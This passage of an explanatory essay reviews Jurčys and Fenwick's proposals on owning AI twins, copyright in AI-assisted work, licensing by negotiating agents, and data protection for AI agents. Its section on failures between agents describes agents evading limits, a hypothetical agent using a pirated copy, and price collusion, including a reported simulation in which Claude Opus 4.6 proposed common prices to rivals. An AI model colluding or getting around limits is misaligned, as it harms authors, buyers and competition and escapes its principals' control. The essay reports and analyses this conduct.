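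Jurcys and colleagues support these conditions with an economic argument. An owner who receives all the benefits of a resource and bears all its costs has a reason to look after it. A lake's sole owner, for instance, loses by overfishing it, while a lake open to everyone may soon run out of fish. They also cite the Coase theorem, which holds that if rights are clear and bargaining costs are close to zero, resources end up being used efficiently whoever owns them first.

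This theory recommends one clear owner, but online data rarely has one. People generate the data, but the companies that store it control it and become its owners in practice. The authors would make the individual the single owner.

The Coase theorem cannot justify that choice. Under the theorem, efficiency does not depend on who the first owner is, so it would support ownership by Amazon as readily as by Rasa. The argument about costs also fails for shared data, because Rasa would not bear the harm if her twin embarrassed a friend. The authors concede that a single owner can become a monopolist and that the theory does not settle who should fairly own a resource.

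The authors choose Rasa because, they argue, an empty data vault is worthless, so the value must come from her data. But her data cannot produce a conversation without a language model, and they also say that the ghost and the shell depend on each other.

### From the data to the twin

Even if Rasa owns her data, she needs a further argument to claim ownership of what a company's software makes from it. Jurčys and his colleagues invoke the tradition of Roman law, whose jurists disagreed about a similar case in which someone made a new thing from another person's materials. Some jurists gave the new thing to the maker, and others gave it to the owner of the materials. Jurčys and his colleagues favour the person who supplied the materials, reasoning that the software behind a twin can change while the data keeps its identity.

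They illustrate the difference with video games, saying that a game avatar is almost 90 percent shell, whereas most of a twin's value comes from the person's data. These proportions are illustrative rather than measured, and Peng's results count against them. If a twin built from 500 answers predicts a person's responses only slightly better than a model that knows nothing about that person, much of the twin's performance comes from the model. Paul AI may depend more on its owner's data, since it answers questions about his published work.

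The authors recognise how much a twin depends on its provider. Someone who buys a mechanical watch no longer needs the manufacturer, and the owner of a fitness tracker needs its app to read the data, but nobody can use a twin without its provider. The authors compare the link between person and twin to an umbilical cord, and argue that ownership is illusory if the provider can cut that link without good reason. They also want people to be able to move their twins between platforms.

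They reply this way to the objection that a twin relies on a company's model, but they describe what ownership would require without explaining how to achieve it. A provider might go bankrupt or withdraw its model, and another model might give different answers from the same data. Creatives Unite's *An ‘AI afterlife’ is now a real option* asks what would happen to a dead person's AI twin if the company closed or its technology became outdated. The authors do not say whether a provider would have to keep a twin running, or who would pay.

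Even if people owned their AI twins, it would still be unclear who owns what the twins write. In Wolters Kluwer's *Who Owns Outputs Generated with AI Twins?*, Fenwick, Jurčys and Vytautas Mizaras discuss an article that someone asks Paul AI to write. They see a case for giving the copyright to Jurčys, to the person who asked or to nobody.

### What "dominion" would add

Fenwick and Jurcys often use the word "dominion" for the control they want people to have over their data. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (2025) defines it as enforceable rights to exclude others from one's data, authorise its use and benefit from its value. People already have some of these powers, including the GDPR's rights of access and erasure. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which protects people against commercial use of their identity, and Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act covers AI copies of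 voices. However, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Digital Twins and the Right of Publicity*, courts often apply the law of the state where the defendant acted, even if the victim's own state gives better protection.

Dominion would go further by making Rasa the owner of any replica a company built of her. She could transfer it, delete it or decide who used it, and she would also have a claim to the money it made.

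This promise is broader than the property argument behind it. That argument depends on a bounded, exclusively controlled asset, so it would not apply if a company built the replica from public posts that were never in Rasa's cloud. Jurčys's example of Scarlett Johansson has the same problem. She declined to record a voice for ChatGPT, and OpenAI then used one that sounded strikingly like hers. By his account, the recording came from another actress, so Johansson could not claim it as her data. A right against imitation would help her more than data ownership would.

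Another objection to treating data as property is that owners can sell it. Solove argues that companies, which have far more bargaining power than consumers, would make people transfer their data and so gain even more control. European law instead treats data protection as a fundamental right, and Ji writes in *The Legal Construction of Data Property Rights* that the GDPR "actively rejects the propertization of data". Under the GDPR, a person who consents to a company's use of their data can later withdraw that consent, whereas someone who sells a bicycle cannot demand it back.

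Jurcys and colleagues have no clear answer to this. In 2021 they gave the freedom to sell or transfer data as a reason to treat it as property. The 2026 article leaves this freedom out of the three conditions and compares a twin to an arm or a face, which people cannot legally sell, but it does not rule out the permanent sale of a twin. It also cites Solove and Woodrow Hartzog for the point that existing privacy rights give people too little control, although Solove rejects property as the remedy.

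In *Beyond Data Ownership*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone doubts that ownership would even give people control over their data. He proposes combining consent requirements with a right to sue for privacy harm. Rasa could then seek compensation if a company harmed her with data she had agreed to share. The twin article lists Cofone among the critics but does not discuss his alternative.

Fenwick and Jurčys propose a "new social contract" that includes dominion, the human-centric model and the private-by-default rule. They add five ethical conditions from the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm. A twin would need a worthwhile purpose and the consent of the person it copies. Its makers would have to tell users that they were not talking to the real person, reduce foreseeable harm, and limit the twin to suitable settings.

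Fenwick and Jurčys also want the law to treat unauthorised copying of a person as a form of identity theft. A UK bill would similarly ban AI replicas made without permission, but MLex reported that it was unlikely to pass without government support. The proposed contract does not specify a regulator or penalties, and it has no rule for twins that contain two people's data.

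## Copyright, AI agents and the limits of data protection law

The question of who owns what an AI twin writes is part of a wider dispute about copyright in anything people make with AI. Jurčys first wrote about that dispute in 2023. In 2026, he wrote about how authors might charge AI companies for using their work and whether data protection law is adequate for AI agents.

### When is AI-assisted work original?

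In February 2023, the French DJ David Guetta posted a concert clip in which the rapper Eminem seemed to perform a new verse. Guetta had asked ChatGPT for lyrics in Eminem's style, used another program, Uberduck, to imitate the rapper's voice, and set the result to dance music. He called the track a joke and said he would not release it, partly because the law was unclear.

Fenwick and Jurcys (2023), in *Originality and the Future of Copyright in an Age of Generative AI*, use this clip to ask whether such work can be copyrighted in the United States. They divide Guetta's process into five steps. He had an idea (conception), typed instructions (prompting), received words and a voice (generation), edited and combined them (refining), and played the result to a crowd (deployment). They accept that a painter never hands over the making of a work so completely, but consider this a difference of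 degree. Because a person starts, shapes and uses the work, they reject the term "AI-generated work" and prefer "co-creation".

US law protects a work if its author created it independently and with a modest degree of creativity. The Supreme Court set the creativity threshold very low in *Feist* (1991), though the alphabetical telephone listings in that case failed to meet it. Fenwick and Jurcys think Guetta's piece easily meets both requirements. He could not predict what the software would produce, but US law also protects accidental results, and they cite an Easter Bunny cake that a supermarket baker botched. They add that a user shouldn't lose copyright because an AI company trained its model unlawfully.

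The cake is a weak comparison because the baker shaped it by hand, however badly, whereas Guetta did not choose the words of the verse. Control over the details has since become the central issue. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) agrees with Fenwick and Jurcys that existing law can deal with AI-assisted work, but concludes that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output of current tools. People can own the parts they create themselves, and their creative arrangement or editing of the rest. On this view, Guetta might own his music and the way he combined the parts, but not the verse.

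Fenwick and Jurcys had already criticised the Office's 2023 policy, which required applicants to disclose AI-generated material. They objected that artists had never before had to disclose their tools, and that the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, forbids making copyright depend on formalities. They also argued that a focus on prompts reflects a misunderstanding of how people create with AI, an objection the 2025 report partly addresses by giving credit for editing. The Office registers some work made with AI, and in the Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026), an artist who uses generative AI describes registering his own.

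The courts have settled only the case where no human is credited as an author. Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with his AI system as its sole author. A federal court ruled against him in August 2023, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that neither the courts nor the Copyright Office has clearly defined how much a human must contribute.

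Jason Allen's lawsuit is a closer test of Fenwick and Jurcys's position. Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image with the AI program Midjourney that won first place in a Colorado State Fair competition in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the image. Allen compares his use of AI to photography, which the Supreme Court accepted as authorship in the 19th century, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. In January 2026, the government asked the court to rule in its favour in the Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case was still undecided in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

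India's Copyright Office has taken a position closer to that of Fenwick and Jurcys. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that the office accepts that AI-generated work can have copyright, but rejected an application naming Thaler's system as author after he refused to change it. South Korea has also moved towards registering AI-assisted works, according to The National Law Review.

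### Letting agents make the deal

The 2023 paper did not address whether AI companies may train on other people's work. In *Agentic Copyright*, published in April 2026, Jurcys and Fenwick propose a way for authors to charge for such training. By then, AI companies and rights holders had made about 280 licensing deals, and the United States alone had 97 copyright suits against AI companies. Large publishers can sue or negotiate, and News Corp's deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million. An individual blogger has no such bargaining power.

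Jurcys and Fenwick argue that transaction costs, the costs of finding the other party, agreeing terms and enforcing them, stand in the way of deals between AI companies and individual authors. An AI company that negotiated separately with millions of authors would spend far more on the negotiations than most of the works are worth to it. Jurcys and Fenwick want AI agents to lower these costs enough for individual authors to strike Coasean bargains, the kind of voluntary deal that the Coase theorem predicts when rights are clear and bargaining costs almost nothing. They call the result "agentic copyright".

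Their example is Alice, a novelist whose agent, ALICE AI, holds her writings and follows rules she has set. It might allow non-commercial text mining for free but charge $0.10 for commercial use. Suppose an AI search company wants to quote her novel in answers to its users. The negotiation could go as follows:

1. The company's agent finds ALICE AI through a shared protocol and says what it wants to use and why.
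2. ALICE AI checks the request against Alice's rules. It offers access to single paragraphs but not for training, requires the company to credit Alice and the book each time, and asks for ten cents per quotation.
3. The company's agent accepts the limits and the credit but offers five cents.
4. Alice allows a discount for bulk orders, so ALICE AI proposes seven cents if the company commits to 1,000 quotations.
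5. The company's agent agrees. ALICE AI logs the deal and releases the passages, and Alice receives $70.

If the agents failed to agree, the company would get no access. The exchange would take a fraction of a second, and Alice would not have to watch it.

This works best for a new book available only through Alice's agent. A company that already has a copy can ignore ALICE AI unless the law makes it pay. Jurcys and Fenwick count it as an advantage that their scheme needs no copyright reform, but they accept that US courts may find some AI training lawful without permission under the fair use doctrine. Alice could then charge only for what the company could not lawfully get elsewhere. Lower transaction costs would not solve that problem, because the Coase theorem also depends on clear rights.

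### What could go wrong between agents

Jurcys and Fenwick expect three kinds of failure. *Miscoordination* happens when agents miss a deal that would benefit both sides. If ALICE AI offers a discount only after three refusals and the company's agent leaves after two, they will never agree. If a dozen agents ask for the novel at once, ALICE AI might treat this as high demand and raise the price until they all leave. Two co-authors' agents might give opposite answers to the same request. People can usually talk through such misunderstandings, but software may repeat the same misunderstanding thousands of times before anyone notices.

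*Conflict* arises when agents' interests diverge and they cannot agree on terms. Jurcys and Fenwick worry that agents will get around technical and legal limits, or switch between options so quickly that they destabilise the market. They give no copyright example, but an obvious one would be a company's agent turning to a pirated copy after ALICE AI refused its request.

*Collusion* is successful cooperation at other people's expense. Publishers' agents might settle on a high fee, for example, or AI companies' agents might jointly hold down what they pay authors. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending-machine business and later noted that the coordination worked. Collusion is hard to police because agents may learn it without any human intending it.

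Jurcys and Fenwick propose three layers of supervision to deal with these failures. The legal-institutional layer is existing law, including copyright, contract and competition law. It is meant to stop companies from treating agents' deals as exempt from ordinary rules. For instance, if ALICE AI licensed a novel whose rights Alice had already sold, a court would apply the same law as if she had signed the licence herself.

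The technical-operational layer covers the protocols, security checks and audits that agents need to deal with each other safely. It is meant to prevent attacks and errors that spread from one agent to many. It would also protect weaker parties such as Alice, whose agent may run on a much worse model than a company's. Agents would have to disclose certain information, explain their offers and keep logs, and Alice's agent could see benchmark terms from other licences.

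The meta-governance layer consists of institutions that watch the whole market and correct miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They might require large operators to submit their pricing or negotiation software for review. Jurčys and Fenwick call this layer arguably the most important, but do not say who would run or fund it, or what powers it would have.

The second layer might also encourage the collusion that the third is supposed to prevent. To protect weaker parties, Jurcys and Fenwick suggest most-favoured-nation terms, which entitle a party to any better deal the other side gives someone else. But these terms can discourage discounts, because a seller who lowers the price for one buyer must lower it for others. Shared benchmark prices can also make it easier for rivals to charge the same amount.

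### The criticisms Jurcys and Fenwick expect

The first criticism is that a single work is worth almost nothing among the vast number used to train a large model. Jurcys and Fenwick agree, and do not expect a meaningful payment for every work. They see better prospects in specialist datasets, recent material and AI systems that look up sources to answer questions. This sensible reply narrows the proposal considerably. Much of the value they describe comes from combining and curating works, and large publishers already own big collections. Alice might earn something from quotations, but probably little from training.

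Another objection is that authors would still need publishers and record labels, which provide money, take risks, market the work and lend it their reputation. Jurčys and Fenwick answer that agents could take over some licensing tasks and force these companies to justify their fees. They expect agents to complement existing licensing or run alongside it at first, and to replace it only later, in a few sectors. They admit that early users would lose money if they gave up established licences before enough buyers had agents.

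Their own example of Taylor Swift shows a further limit. She signed over the recordings of her first six albums to her label, but could later make new versions because she had kept her rights as a songwriter. An agent could not have licensed the original recordings for her while somebody else owned them. Agentic copyright would help authors who still hold their rights, but would not improve the contracts in which other authors give theirs away.

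The last criticism is that requiring every author to agree to every use might seem fair but prevent uses that benefit many people. Jurcys and Fenwick accept this, and argue that cheap, flexible licences can avoid a choice between total control and free copying. Schools and libraries, for example, could use one agent to buy access for all their readers. However, Jurcys and Fenwick do not explain what happens when an author refuses a use that would greatly benefit the public. ALICE AI might also charge a critic for a quotation that fair use allows for free.

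Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. The paper includes no trials of bargaining between agents or of its supervision layers. Jurcys and Fenwick have deployed Paul AI and a similar twin of Fenwick, Mark AI, but these answer questions and do not negotiate or take payment. Paid access itself is realistic, since the search company Perplexity already shares subscription revenue with publishers whose articles its browser uses.

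### Agents and data protection law

Agentic copyright depends on agents that follow their owners' instructions exactly. Four months later, in The National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026), Jurčys described less predictable agents that set their own intermediate steps and may revise their goals. If he is right, Alice cannot be sure that ALICE AI will follow her rules. Such an agent could also do much of the prompting and refining itself, which weakens the 2023 paper's claim that a human is always involved in creative work.

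Jurčys argues that several duties under the GDPR and similar laws do not fit such agents. *Consent* requires a company to tell people what they are agreeing to, and *purpose limitation* requires it to collect data for specified purposes. But a company that tells an agent to "map regional market sentiment" cannot know in advance which websites the agent will visit or whose data it will collect. The GDPR also requires companies to check whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose, but an agent that counts someone's steps might start inferring burnout or heart disease without this check.

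He makes a similar argument about *data minimisation*, the duty to collect no more data than necessary, because agents become more useful as they learn more about a person. He also thinks the distinction between personal and non-personal data is collapsing, since an agent can combine apparently anonymous details to learn about someone.

These difficulties are real, but they do not show that the law is obsolete. The company that deploys the agent bears the duties and can limit the agent's access to data and tools. If the company cannot predict what the agent will do with people's health data, the law may require it not to deploy the agent. Jurčys mentions the view that companies could comply by declaring a broad purpose at the start, but does not explain in detail why this would fail.

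The law professor Ana Beduschi argues in the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds* that the GDPR remains a suitable baseline but needs support from wider rules on accountability and fundamental rights. The ICO, the UK regulator, says in *Data protection and privacy risks* that many of the problems with agents resemble those of other AI systems, although agents may make some worse and add new ones. The law firm Osborne Clarke, commenting on guidance from the Spanish regulator, advises companies to define an agent's tools, memory and degree of autonomy before deploying it.

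Jurčys tentatively suggests that the law should stop treating people as passive data subjects and recognise the value of their data. He argues more firmly that companies must check compliance while an agent is running instead of relying on fixed policies. He also thinks it may be worth keeping data private by default and processing it locally where feasible, much as in the user-held data model.

The second recommendation most directly addresses his objections, because a running check could stop the fitness agent before it made a medical inference. Local processing would keep the step counts from the agent's developer but would not by itself prevent the inference. It would also do little for people whose posts a company's agent collects from the open web.

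### The LRT interview

Jurčys discussed the wider effects of AI in *‘Things could drift toward Black Mirror’* (2026), an interview with Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT. He said the biggest battle over data now concerns readings from smartwatches, smart rings and similar devices. He wants people's own devices to process this data, "so that the algorithm comes to the person". He also encourages people to record more of their lives through diaries and sensors, which makes where they store those records more important.

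Jurčys mentioned *Black Mirror*, the television series about the dark side of technology, while discussing simulated conversations with people who have died. He said such a system makes the collected data interactive but does not make anyone immortal. He also warned that the boundary between public and private life may almost disappear.

Jurčys most fears that society will split between people with access to digital tools and people without. He thinks that anyone willing to make some effort can still reach an expert level quickly, but that the gap will widen fast if people do not make that effort. He gave no figures for this. The same divide could affect agentic copyright, because authors with poor agents, or none, would be at a disadvantage against AI companies.

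Jurčys asked how far people control AI development and whether to constrain it, but did not answer either question. When asked whether AI will replace humans, he said the better question is who serves whom. He argued that data controllers currently have all the power and that people should use this moment to shift the balance. He does not think they can do this by withdrawing from technology, and hopes each person will experiment with AI tools and decide which data to give away.
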